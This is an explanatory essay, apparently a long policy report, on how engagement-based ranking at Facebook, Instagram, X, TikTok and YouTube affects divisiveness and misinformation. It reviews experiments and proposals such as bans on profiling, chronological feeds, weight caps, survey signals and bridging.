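Facebook measured its success in points. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a significant comment or reshare was worth 30, with multipliers for how closely the people were connected. Before multipliers, four significant comments scored 120 points, while a hundred likes scored 100.

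The change mostly worked by Facebook's own measures. Time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Posts shared by close connections were also more trustworthy than those from distant acquaintances. But when the company surveyed users that summer, many felt their feeds had got worse.

That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive material was doing best. One BuzzFeed list about things white people say had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. The company's news videos and articles about animals and self-care had trouble getting noticed. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the new formula had led it to increase its share of negative posts from half to 80%. Spanish parties told Facebook's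 researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

BuzzFeed and the political parties had an interest in blaming Facebook's ranking change. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018, and a party that runs a nasty campaign has a motive to blame the software. Breitbart, a divisive publication, lost 46% of its traffic in the same period, so the change didn't reward every divisive publisher. A research firm found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose 43% over 15 months, but those months followed the clashes over Catalan independence, which could account for much of the rise. Facebook's spokesman pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

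Facebook's internal tests are better evidence. The ranking formula boosted posts that seemed likely to get comments and shares as they were passed along a chain of reshares. Less false content spread when data scientists reduced that boost for civic and health posts, and Facebook adopted the change for those topics in spring 2020. According to an internal memo quoted by Hagey and Horwitz, Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend it more widely if that meant a material loss of interactions. The change worked without anyone judging individual posts, so it is an example of a ranking constraint reducing harm, though Facebook could drop it at any time.

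### The case that users seek it out

Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) reviewed the behavioural research in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*. They concluded that participants in the public debate overestimate how much false and inflammatory content the average user sees, how far algorithms are responsible for it, and how much social media contributes to broader problems such as polarisation. On their reading, a small group of strongly motivated people accounts for most of the exposure.

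David Rothschild, one of the review's authors, told Undark in *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024) that it is "very, very rare" for people to start with baking videos on YouTube and end up on Nazi websites. Milli and colleagues, whose own findings are often cited for the opposite view, note that after early fears of recommendation "rabbit holes" on YouTube, studies found that people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites.

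A serious objection to the stronger claims about algorithms is that users' own choices may explain what they see. If people subscribe to an extremist channel and visit it directly, limiting recommendations won't affect those visits. A ranker that learns from their behaviour may also be showing them what they would have chosen anyway. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), which reanalyses Milli and colleagues' data, describes a common criticism of automated audits, that researchers can't say a ranker amplifies anything without controlling for users' behaviour.

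The Bluesky experiment offers some support for the idea of a small, active minority. According to a summary of the study, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, only 13.6% of participants reacted to anything toxic, and three quarters of those reactions came from the most active 5%.

But the two sides are partly measuring different things. Milli and colleagues found angrier and more partisan tweets in ordinary feeds, and most of these wouldn't count as misinformation or extremism. A ranker can show people a worse selection of political posts than they would like without leading them to extremist websites. Their survey results also address part of the criticism about learned preferences, since participants said they were less keen to see the political tweets the ranker chose.

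Low average exposure can also hide heavy exposure among a few users. Suppose one user in a hundred sees 50 extreme posts a day and the rest see none, so the average is half a post. A ranking constraint would be useless if that user found all 50 through subscriptions, but if 40 of them came from recommendations, a limit on repetition would reduce that user's exposure without affecting the other 99. Budak and colleagues' argument counts heavily against blaming rankers for what the typical user believes, but much less against limiting what rankers show the heaviest consumers.

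### Polarisation in a simulated network

A different objection is that social networks would divide people even without an engagement ranker. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) tested this with 500 simulated users, each played by a language model with a persona based on a respondent to a US election survey. The users could post about the news, repost, and follow one another. After 10,000 steps, only about 8% of the ties between partisans crossed party lines. A tenth of the posts had received 90% of the reposts, and users who were more partisan had slightly more followers.

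Larooij and Törnberg attribute this to reposting. A repost shows an account to new people, some of whom follow it and then see more of its posts. If people repost what provokes them, provocative accounts gain followers and become more central in the network itself.

Half of each simulated feed on the basic platform consisted of widely reposted posts from accounts the user didn't follow. This is a crude form of engagement ranking, although the paper describes the platform as having no recommendation algorithm. A version that showed those posts in chronological order instead better shows the effect of removing engagement ranking. In that version, the most popular account had an average of 56 followers, down from 203, so engagement ranking had caused much of the concentration of attention. However, political segregation did not improve, and the link between partisanship and influence grew stronger.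 Other changes did little better. Promoting posts that showed empathy and reasoning raised the share of cross-party ties only to about 13%.

Törnberg's later work weakens the finding on segregation. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, used the same framework but questioned the simulated users before they had interacted with anyone. Every Democrat already called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every Republican said the same of Democrats. The likely reason is the way the personas were written. A survey records where people stand on every topic but not how much they care, and the language model treated each answer as an instruction that always applied.

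The researchers then deleted a few lines from the personas, such as whom the person loved or hated and which party they belonged to, and left the feed unchanged. Cross-party ties rose from almost none to near the 21.5% that an earlier study had found among US legislators on Twitter. This doesn't prove that real networks would integrate, because legislators aren't typical users and no version of the personas matched all of the real-world figures. But the original segregation may have come largely from the personas, so it can't show how much the ranker contributed.

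Other simulations have the same weakness. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) reproduced a separate study of echo chambers and found that the effect weakened when the simulated users had a simpler design. The argument about reposting does have some independent support. *Segregation Before Polarization* (2026) used a conventional mathematical model, which represented opinions as numbers and involved no language model. Echo chambers in that model depended heavily on whether users could repost. Recommending posts by similarity of opinion also encouraged them, so the network and the recommender both contributed.

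### Evidence that would separate the two views

The best test would change the ranker and track everything people see, including what they reach through search, subscriptions and links. If people mostly seek out hostile or extreme material, those who lose it from their feeds should find it elsewhere. If the ranker is responsible, their total exposure should fall and stay down, and they should be no less satisfied when asked later. Researchers would have to break down the results by how much of this material people saw at the start, because an average could hide a large effect on a few heavy users or their shift to other routes.

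Researchers need to measure the effects on attitudes separately. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that switching people from a chronological to an algorithmic feed made their opinions more conservative, whereas earlier experiments on Meta's platforms had found no political effects.

Experiments on individuals can't test what the Polish parties described. If a platform changes the feeds of 1% of users, a party's social media team still writes for the other 99%. To find out whether the formula changes what people publish, a platform would have to change it for whole countries at different times and compare the posts. Facebook came close to such a comparison in 2020, when it was already weakening the credit for reshares in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar.

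## Limits on the data a ranker may use

A ranker can respond only to behaviour it has data about, so the most direct constraint is to forbid it from using some of that data. The strictest proposals ban profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. Others forbid only implicit signals such as viewing time, or allow behavioural data once the user has agreed to it. Under each of these rules, the company still has ways to make up for the data it loses.

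### Feeds without profiling

Without profiling, a ranker can't estimate how likely a particular user is to comment on a post. It can still sort posts by time, by their popularity in a region or by how well they match a search. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, wants platforms to let people opt out of personalisation but still choose accounts to follow. It objects to personalisation based on data the platform has observed or inferred.

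The DSA requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't use profiling, and they have chosen different replacements. Meta's *New Features and Additional Transparency Measures* (2023) describes options for Europeans to see Stories and Reels only from accounts they follow, newest first, and to get search results based only on the words they type. CheckFirst's *Understanding Your New Rights Under the EU's Digital Services Act* reports that TikTok users who turn off personalisation get a feed of popular videos.

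A popularity feed is much closer to ordinary engagement ranking than a chronological feed is, because it can keep the ranking formula and replace each user's predicted probabilities with the average for all users. Suppose the probabilities in the earlier example of the family photo, the news explainer and the hostile post were averages for all viewers. The hostile post would still come first for everyone, including people who would never have commented on it. A ban on profiling stops the tailoring, but provocative posts still gain an advantage unless the ban also rules out ranking by engagement.

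### Feeds without implicit signals

A ban on implicit signals would still allow a personalized feed based on follows and explicit signals. Platforms have already been adding explicit signals. EMARKETER's *Instagram gives users more say in their Reels feeds, boosting interest-based targeting* describes a control that shows people the topics Instagram infers they like and lets them ask for more or less of each.

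Limiting a ranker to explicit signals mainly reduces the amount of data it has. Someone who watches 200 short videos produces 200 viewing times, but only two explicit signals if they react on purpose to one video in a hundred. The ranker would have to fill the gap with the reactions of people who follow similar accounts. A new user who had followed nobody and answered no questions would get something close to a feed ranked by popularity.

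Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, compared the two kinds of signal on TikTok. They found a way to copy one automated account's viewing history to several new ones, so that accounts with the same history could then behave differently. In one test, all the accounts had a history of watching cooking videos. Over the next 200 videos, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for accounts that skipped it and 4.75% for accounts that marked it "Not Interested". The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from the share of cooking videos shown to an account with no interest in cooking.

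The accounts that tapped "Not Interested" had watched each cooking video first, so the explicit signal outweighed the implicit one. In ten of 15 further runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, tapping the button reduced videos on the topic more than skipping them did. In the other five, the two had about the same effect. An explicit signal can therefore steer a feed very well, at least if the user gives it every time, as Kaplan and colleagues' accounts did.

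The researchers then had some accounts start watching the topic again. Among accounts that had skipped it, the topic came back in all five cooking runs, four of the five fitness runs and two of the five betting runs. It came back less often among accounts that had used "Not Interested". If the ranker couldn't use viewing time, a brief lapse would not be enough to bring the topic back. This is a good argument for banning the use of viewing time for gambling or dieting videos.

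Legislators would have to decide what counts as an implicit signal. Researchers usually class a like as explicit, but *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) found through interviews that people sometimes like a post because they appreciate it and sometimes to tell the algorithm what they want. A like given only in appreciation is weak evidence of what the person wants to see next.

A rule against using viewing time would also have to specify which uses it forbids. A ranker can take viewing time as an input. Engineers can also train the ranker to predict viewing time from other data, or use viewing time to decide which of two versions of the ranker to keep. If the rule covers only the input, the company can still build a ranker that maximises viewing time.

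### Behavioural data only with consent

Under an opt-in rule, a platform may use a person's behaviour to personalise recommendations only after that person agrees. California's SB 976 takes this approach to children's feeds and requires a parent's consent. People could also consent to the use of some data but not the rest. In *Moving Toward More Responsible Recommendations*, Gahntz (2023) argued for giving users fine-grained control over the data behind recommendations, including what the platform has inferred about them. Mozilla gives the example of someone who wants YouTube to ignore their Google searches.

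Under an opt-in rule, the platform can still learn a lot about people who refuse to have their viewing recorded. Suppose 30% of users agree, and their data shows that people who follow several fitness accounts tend to watch dieting videos to the end. The platform can then make the same prediction about the other 70% from the accounts they follow, without recording what they watch. An opt-in rule prevents this only if it also forbids predictions about people who have refused.

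### How a permitted signal replaces a banned one

The same substitution can weaken any ban on particular data. Suppose a platform has 1,000 teenage users, and 100 of them linger over dieting videos. A new rule bars the ranker from using viewing time but allows follows and likes. Of the 100 who linger, 80 follow a fitness account, compared with 90 of the other 900. Among followers and non-followers alike, 60% of those who linger have liked a "before and after" photo, compared with 20% of the rest.

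| Permitted information | Teenagers who fit | Number who linger | Share who linger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Follows a fitness account | 170 | 80 | 47% |
| Follows one and has liked a "before and after" photo | 66 | 48 | 73% |
| Doesn't follow a fitness account | 830 | 20 | 2% |

With viewing time, the ranker could directly identify the 100 teenagers who had lingered over dieting videos. Without it, the ranker can send those videos to everyone who follows a fitness account and still reach 80 of the 100. It also reaches 90 teenagers who hadn't lingered over any, so the ban makes the targeting less accurate and exposes some new people. A real ranker can combine hundreds of permitted signals instead of relying on one.

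A ranker that may not use how long teenagers linger on dieting videos could use the fitness accounts they follow instead. The company would first have to know that people who follow those accounts tend to linger on the videos, which it could learn from data collected before the ban, from adults or from users who have consented. Forbidding those sources as well would help, but the ranker could then learn to predict likes, and follows probably predict those too. A rule could instead require that teenagers who are drawn to dieting videos get no more of them than others do. That rule would limit what the ranker shows, and somebody would need the forbidden data to check compliance.

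### Facebook and Instagram without the ranker

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reported the best-known early test of a chronological feed. The academics worked with Meta, which showed randomly chosen, consenting users the newest posts first on Facebook or Instagram for three months around the 2020 US election. The comparison groups kept the ranked feed.

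According to the research team's summary, NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), people with the ranked feed spent 73% more time per day on the platforms than the average US user, and people with the chronological feed spent 37% more. Switching to the chronological feed therefore cut time by about a fifth. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* notes that participants moved to other platforms, so people might move to another company's ranker if a rule covered only one company.

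The content changed in both directions.

| Type of content | Average share on Facebook | Change with chronological feed | Average share on Instagram | Change with chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

Facebook users also saw more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. None of these changes significantly affected polarisation, political knowledge or the other main attitudes in the study.

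The fall in uncivil posts fits the evidence that engagement ranking favours hostility. The rise in untrustworthy sources probably came from losing Facebook's demotions along with its personalisation. A ban on profiling need not have that effect, because a platform can demote an unreliable source for everyone without using data about readers.

The size of the rise is in dispute. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking during the experiment, many of them to limit the spread of unreliable news after the election. The "normal" feed used for comparison therefore contained less unreliable news than usual. Using a separate Meta dataset, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% in this period.

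If the emergency changes caused that whole drop, and the drop applied throughout the experiment, the chronological feed would have had about 28% more untrustworthy content than Facebook's usual feed, instead of 69% more. This estimate is rough because the drop began on election day, more than five weeks into the experiment, and the two studies defined untrustworthy sources differently. Even so, the chronological feed probably showed more untrustworthy content than the usual feed, though by less than 69%.

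The null result on attitudes is also limited because three months may be too short to show an effect and, as Milli and colleagues point out, the experiment left out any influence of ranking on what people post.

### Switching X's ranker on and off

Participants in the Meta study had used ranked feeds for years before the researchers turned ranking off. In their 2023 experiment on X, Gauthier and colleagues also tested the effect of turning it on. Of their 4,965 American participants, 76% had been using the ranked "For You" feed, which was X's default, and 24% the chronological "Following" feed. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it. X had no part in the study.

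The table compares people who switched with people who started on the same feed and stayed there, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Switched to the ranked feed | Switched to the chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that the investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
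| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first four effects of switching to the ranked feed were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching away from it were. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched called the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. About three times as many participants had started on the ranked feed, so a small sample doesn't explain the lack of significant effects in the other direction.

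Gauthier and colleagues trace the asymmetry to the accounts people followed. The ranked feed showed more conservative posts and more political activists, and people who switched to it began following some of those activists. By the end, 11.7% of the people who switched followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. If they had switched back, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts. People who left the ranked feed kept the accounts they already followed, so the posts they cared about most may not have changed much.

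Nearly every proposal lets a feed use the list of accounts a person follows, because the person chose them. But that list also reflects what the ranker recommended in the past, so over time it becomes a proxy for data the ranker is no longer allowed to use. Someone who opts out after five years on a platform will therefore see less change than someone who opts out on the day they join. The lasting effect of past recommendations may also explain why the Meta study found no effect on attitudes.

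One reason for caution is that the people who started on the chronological feed had chosen it. They were older, better educated and more interested in hard news. The results hold after adjusting for such differences, but the groups may have differed in ways the survey didn't measure, such as their desire for control. The data on follows came from only about 550 participants. The changes in opinion seem to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents. A platform with a different owner might shift opinions in another political direction or not at all.

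### What chronological order rewards

Sorting by time favours accounts that post a lot, so it isn't neutral even though nobody chooses the weights. Suppose a user follows 50 accounts, of which 48 post once a day and two post once an hour. The two busy accounts produce half of the feed's 96 daily posts. If one of them doubles its output, its share rises from 25% to 40%, whether or not anyone wants to read the extra posts. The time at which an account posts also matters, because a user who reads the latest 20 posts covers about five hours and misses a friend who posted before that.

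On X, news outlets supplied 26.7% of the posts in Gauthier and colleagues' chronological feeds and 11.3% in the ranked ones. News organisations post often, which may account for part of the gap, but X's ranker may also have demoted their posts for other reasons, and the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

In a simulation, *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) found that a chronological feed spread users' retweets more evenly over the accounts they already followed because, unlike a ranked feed, it didn't favour accounts popular with similar users. The chronological feed reduced engagement by an average of 1.5 retweets per user, but increased it in about a third of the months.

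If a whole platform switched to chronological order, authors would have a reason to post more often. Neither field experiment could detect this effect. A platform could limit it by capping the number of posts per author, but the cap would itself be a form of ranking.

### Defaults and opt-outs

Unlike a ban, an opt-out helps only the people who use it. In Gauthier and colleagues' study, 24% of participants were on the chronological feed, which is fairly high for a setting that people have to choose. But X displayed the choice as a tab at the top of the app, and the study recruited active users who were willing to answer surveys. Far fewer people use controls that take more effort. Social Media Today relayed a report, based on unnamed insiders, that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision turned on by the end of 2022, and that only a single-digit percentage of the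 parents supervising them had changed any settings. Parental supervision isn't a feed control, but it also requires people to look for a setting.

Design can make an opt-out nearly useless. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) describes how Facebook and Instagram put people back on the profiled feed whenever they reopened the app or moved between its sections. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued, and in October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to remember users' choice and make the option easy to find. The court reasoned that repeatedly having to choose leads to "choice fatigue".

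The Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. It accepted a small downward arrow beside "For You" as a clear enough route to the other feed. Bits of Freedom had also complained that the non-profiled version lacked essential functions, but the court didn't rule on this because the group had attached no claim to it. A platform could therefore offer an opt-out that is easy to find and lasts, but leads to a worse product. Meta introduced the changes for most Dutch users in January 2026 and has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court.

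Controls over individual recommendations vary in effectiveness. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* used data that 22,722 volunteers shared on their YouTube recommendations in an experiment from the early 2020s. It measured how often YouTube recommended videos similar to ones the volunteers had rejected. Blocking a channel prevented 43% of these recommendations, removing a video from the watch history 29%, disliking a video 12%, and clicking "Not interested" 11%.

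TikTok's button worked far better in Kaplan and colleagues' test, but their test accounts had short histories and tapped it on every video about a topic. Mozilla's volunteers used YouTube normally, and many had probably given it years of other signals. TikTok also makes its button hard to find, since users have to open the "Share" menu or hold a finger on the video.

The alternative is to make the non-profiled feed the default and let people opt in to profiling. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, has argued that people wouldn't like it. In remarks quoted by Social Media Today, he said that when Instagram tested a feed limited to followed accounts, people used the app less and reported being less satisfied over time. Their friends then received fewer likes and comments and also used it less. Mosseri gave no figures, and Instagram has a financial interest in the conclusion. But Milli and colleagues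 also found that people slightly preferred Twitter's ranked selection overall, so a chronological default would probably disappoint some users.

Mosseri added that many people in the tests forgot which feed they were on. If that is typical, most people will stay with the default, and the legislator's choice of default will matter more than the quality of the switch. Fabbri notes that nobody yet knows how many people will use the non-profiled feeds. In August 2025 the European Commission invited bids for research into how often people use such controls.

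## Changes to what the ranker maximises

A popularity feed that uses no personal data can still put a hostile political post at the top, because its formula rewards comments. Constraints on the objective change that formula. A company or a regulator can cap or remove the weight on a predicted action, make the ranker count users' stated opinions of posts as well as their behaviour, or replace engagement with another target.

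### Capping a weight

In the earlier example, a like had a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 10. The table shows the scores after the comment weight drops to 1, and then after the ranker also adds 0.5 times the predicted chance that this user would call the post worthwhile.

| Post | Comment weight 10 | Comment weight 1 | Chance of "worthwhile" | Comment weight 1 plus survey term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
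| Family photo | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| News explainer | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Hostile political post | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Lowering the comment weight puts the photo first. The hostile post still ranks above the explainer because this user is four times as likely to comment on it. A smaller cut would also have moved the hostile post off the top, since it ties with the photo when a comment counts twice as much as a like. However, lowering the comment weight would also push down a friend's request for advice, which ranks where it does because of predicted comments.

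The cap needs no judgement about any post, but a company could easily get round it. It has to limit the weight on comments relative to the weight on likes, because the company could otherwise shrink the weight on likes instead. The company could also split one signal into several. Suppose a comment can have at most twice the weight of a like, and the ranker starts predicting two more actions, opening the comment thread and staying in it for a minute, each as likely as a comment. With a weight of 2 on each of the three, the hostile post scores 0.56 and the photo 0.32. To prevent this, the cap would have to apply to the combined weight of related actions, and someone would have to decide which actions are related.

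### Facebook's rule for political posts

A ranking change limited to certain topics works only where software can recognise those topics. In 2020, Facebook reduced the credit posts got for predicted interactions further down a chain of reshares, but only for posts that a classifier recognised as civic or health-related. Facebook staff later proposed in an internal document to remove that credit for all posts, because they knew the civic classifier missed a lot of content in many of the countries the company considered at risk.

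The company went further in 2021, when it began testing changes to how it ranked political posts. *Political Content in Feeds* (Stepanov and Gupta, 2021), a company post that Meta kept updating, announced that the tests gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share a political post, and more to how likely they were to react negatively to it. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites a stronger description from the Wall Street Journal, that Facebook took away "all weight" for predicted comments and shares. People in the tests said they saw less content that they didn't find valuable. Facebook adopted the change worldwide in July 2022 but published no effect sizes. Political posts made up only about 3% of what people saw, so most of the feed stayed the same.

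Facebook also tried demoting posts on "sensitive" topics as much as possible, a cruder change that Zuckerberg and Meta's board ordered in late 2021, according to a January 2023 Wall Street Journal report. Views of news publishers that Facebook rated as high quality then fell more than views of outlets that users trusted less. Complaints about misinformation rose, and donations through Facebook's fundraising tool fell. According to The Washington Times (2023), an internal analysis found that heavy demotion came at a "high and inefficient cost", and by the summer of 2022 Meta had settled for the more gradual approach.

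The three posts suggest one reason the two methods might differ. If Facebook halved the score of everything political, the explainer would score 0.15, while the hostile post would score 0.44 and still beat the photo. If it removed the comment weight from political posts instead, the explainer would score 0.10 and the hostile post 0.08. Removing the comment weight takes away the advantage that provocative posts have over sober ones on the same topic, which blanket demotion preserves.

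Both methods can still reduce the audience for news. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) analysed reactions to news over nearly a decade. The ranker changed many times in that period, so the paper can't isolate the effect of this change.

Meta changed course in January 2025. Its *Our Approach to Political Content* says the company will treat political posts more like other posts and may recommend them from accounts people don't follow. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, said that many users had asked for such posts and that it had "proven impractical to draw a red line" around political content (The Washington Times, 2025). A weight cap on every post would not need that line, but Zuckerberg had already resisted extending the 2020 change to all posts.

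### Asking users about posts

In the table, the survey term moves the hostile post to last place only because the comment weight has already been lowered. With a comment weight of 10 and the same survey term, the photo scores 0.75, the explainer 0.70 and the hostile post 1.03. The survey term would need a weight of more than 1.2, instead of 0.5, to put the photo ahead. A law that only required platforms to take users' opinions into account would therefore let them give those opinions too little weight to change the ranking.

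Platforms can't ask users about every post, so they ask about a small random sample and train a model to predict the answers for the rest. Of the seven major platforms with staff at a workshop that Cunningham and colleagues wrote up, five already used surveys about individual posts. The best public evidence of an effect on harmful content comes from a 15-day Facebook test in 2020, which covered only political content. Ranking posts partly by whether users were predicted to call them "worth your time" reduced views of misinformation by 12%. Smaller companies may be less likely to use surveys this way. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* found that many platforms use surveys to gauge general sentiment but not to rank posts, because the answers are noisy and the questions annoy people.

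Few people answer surveys. On the film site MovieLens, members ignored 98.8% of prompts asking how they expected to rate films they hadn't seen (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, *You Know What You Will Like*, 2026). But those who did answer predicted their ratings more accurately than recommender systems trained on many people's ratings. Survey answers can therefore contain information that the behavioural data lack, and *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) cites work on video platforms that suggests the same. However, the people who answer may differ from those who don't. A platform can give more weight to answers from under-represented groups, but it can correct only for characteristics it has recorded, such as age or activity, and not for something like patience.

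Ranking by predicted survey answers may also bring engagement back in indirectly. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking randomly chosen viewers how well a video matches their interests, then training a small model to predict their answers. The model's inputs include the main ranker's predictions of engagement. Of the videos that Meta's older rules of thumb identified as matching someone's interests, 48.3% actually did. The new model raises that share to 63.2%, so more than a third of the videos it identifies are still wrong. At the 2024 workshop, one platform reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, which means they accounted for about 4% of the variation.

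Random errors do less damage than that figure suggests. If a weak model moved each of the three "worthwhile" predictions halfway towards their average of 0.60, the scores would be 0.545, 0.47 and 0.385, and the hostile post would still be last. It would overtake the explainer only if its "worthwhile" prediction were above 0.72 instead of 0.30. An error that large is more likely to be systematic. For instance, a model trained mostly on friendly comment threads might treat any predicted comment as a sign that the user would value the post.

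A platform can test whether ranking by predicted survey answers improves the real answers by surveying people who get the new ranking and people who don't. In Meta's test on more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.84%, so the predictions were good enough. Total engagement also rose by 5.2%. High ratings and engagement can therefore be compatible targets for entertainment videos, but the test can't show whether Meta would have kept a survey signal that reduced engagement.

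Small changes in a question's wording also affect the answers. Participants in the workshop reported that people answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make others angry. "Worth your time" is such a low bar that most answers cluster at the top of the scale, so YouTube offered one negative option and four positive ones, up to "absolutely outstanding".

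### Long-term user value

The most developed proposal for a new target is *Better Feeds* (2025), written by researchers and industry experts convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University. As an alternative to both today's feeds and chronological ones, it proposes that platforms optimise for long-term user value, which it defines as outcomes in line with "users' deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences". In the terms of Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the ranker should serve the reflective self.

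The definition leaves each platform to work out its own measure, but the institute restricts what may count as evidence. A companion note, *Long-Term User Value* (2025), treats the preferences people set through controls as the most reliable source. Where those are missing, a platform may use the accounts people follow, survey answers, or predictions of how people who weren't surveyed would answer. A platform can't treat engagement with a recommendation as sufficient evidence. If many users regret their time on the platform or report a loss of self-control, the institute takes that as a sign that the design has failed.

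Platforms would also have to publish their input data, ranking weights, measures of long-term value and the measures they use to judge their product teams. The version of the guidelines written for EU policymakers makes long-term value the default for everyone, even at the expense of short-term engagement. A platform that knows too little about what is valuable to minors would have to give them a non-personalised feed. Platforms would check the effects with year-long holdouts.

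Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Workshop participants estimated that a few per cent of users on most platforms use controls other than following accounts. Follow lists are more common, but they also reflect what the ranker recommended in the past, as Gauthier and colleagues found on X. For most people, the main source of evidence is therefore predictions from surveys.

The freedom to choose a measure is a bigger weakness. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Meta employees, compared three survey questions in 18 countries. The first asked whether a video matched the viewer's interests, the second whether it was worth their time, and the third how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. The answers overlapped only partly. Bakhshi and colleagues favoured the third question because it best predicted whether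 people came back the next day. That question is explicit and forward-looking, and Meta could plausibly present it as a measure of long-term value, but the team chose it because it predicted usage.

Whether users return is a weak test of whether they benefit. In Kleinberg and colleagues' example, a user came back for a seven-item session worth 1 and would also have come back for one worth 7. People stop returning only when the benefit disappears, so a ranker that maximises retention would avoid the worst outcome in the model but would not necessarily favour the best one. Regret surveys could help distinguish the two sessions, provided somebody other than the platform ran them.

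### Bridging

Ranking by users' own answers can also produce a partisan feed. When Milli and colleagues did this with tweets, the feed contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side but about as many on the other. Bridging ranks items higher when people who usually disagree both approve of them. If a and b are the approval rates in two groups, the simplest version is

bridging score = min(a, b)

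Consider a post that 95% of one group and 25% of the other approve of, and a second post with 55% approval in both. The groups are the same size. The first post has the higher average, 60% against 55%. The second has the higher minimum, 55% against 25%, so a bridging ranker puts it first. A platform could also blend the two measures:

score = (1 − λ) × average + λ × minimum

Here λ ranges from 0 (ordinary popularity) to 1 (pure bridging). The second post ranks higher once λ exceeds one seventh, so even a small weight on bridging can change the order.

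Twitter has used a form of bridging since its Birdwatch project, now Community Notes, to decide which user-written corrections to display beneath posts. It doesn't need party labels because it infers the main division among raters from their past ratings. Its researchers reported in 2022 that people found the resulting notes more helpful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Facebook study from 2020, in which comments that appealed to a politically mixed audience tended to be much better than comments that appealed to one side. The non-profit network Sparkable applies the idea to whole posts and promotes those rated highly by people who have disagreed in the past. The video site Dailymotion, which the Knight-Georgetown Institute groups with Sparkable, recommends videos with different opinions on the same topic but doesn't require both sides to approve of them.

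Ranking by minimum approval can place a minority's complaints about its treatment low. Suppose one group makes up 90% of users. If 95% of the majority and 25% of the minority approve of a post attacking the minority, its average approval is 88%. A pos­t complaining about the minority's treatment, with those figures reversed, averages 32%. Both posts have a minimum of 25%. Bridging therefore removes the attack's large advantage, but it ranks the complaint no higher than the attack, and below any bland post that a third of each group likes. It also doesn't measure whether a post is true, since people on both sides may approve of the same falsehood.

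### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankers without help from the platforms. Three won a design competition, and the researchers added two of their own, which Google's Jigsaw unit partly funded. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds, sent the top posts to the researchers' server and displayed the altered list. The team randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to one of the five rankers or to a control group with the normal feed. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 election.

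The main outcome was affective polarisation, meaning how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The effects below are in standard deviations.

| Ranker | Change to the feed | Effect on polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raises posts and comments that show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Does the same, and lowers insults, identity attacks and outrage | −0.042 |
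| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones that defy stereotypes of either party | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones a language model expects both parties to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserts relevant news from 95 credible and politically varied sources | −0.044 |

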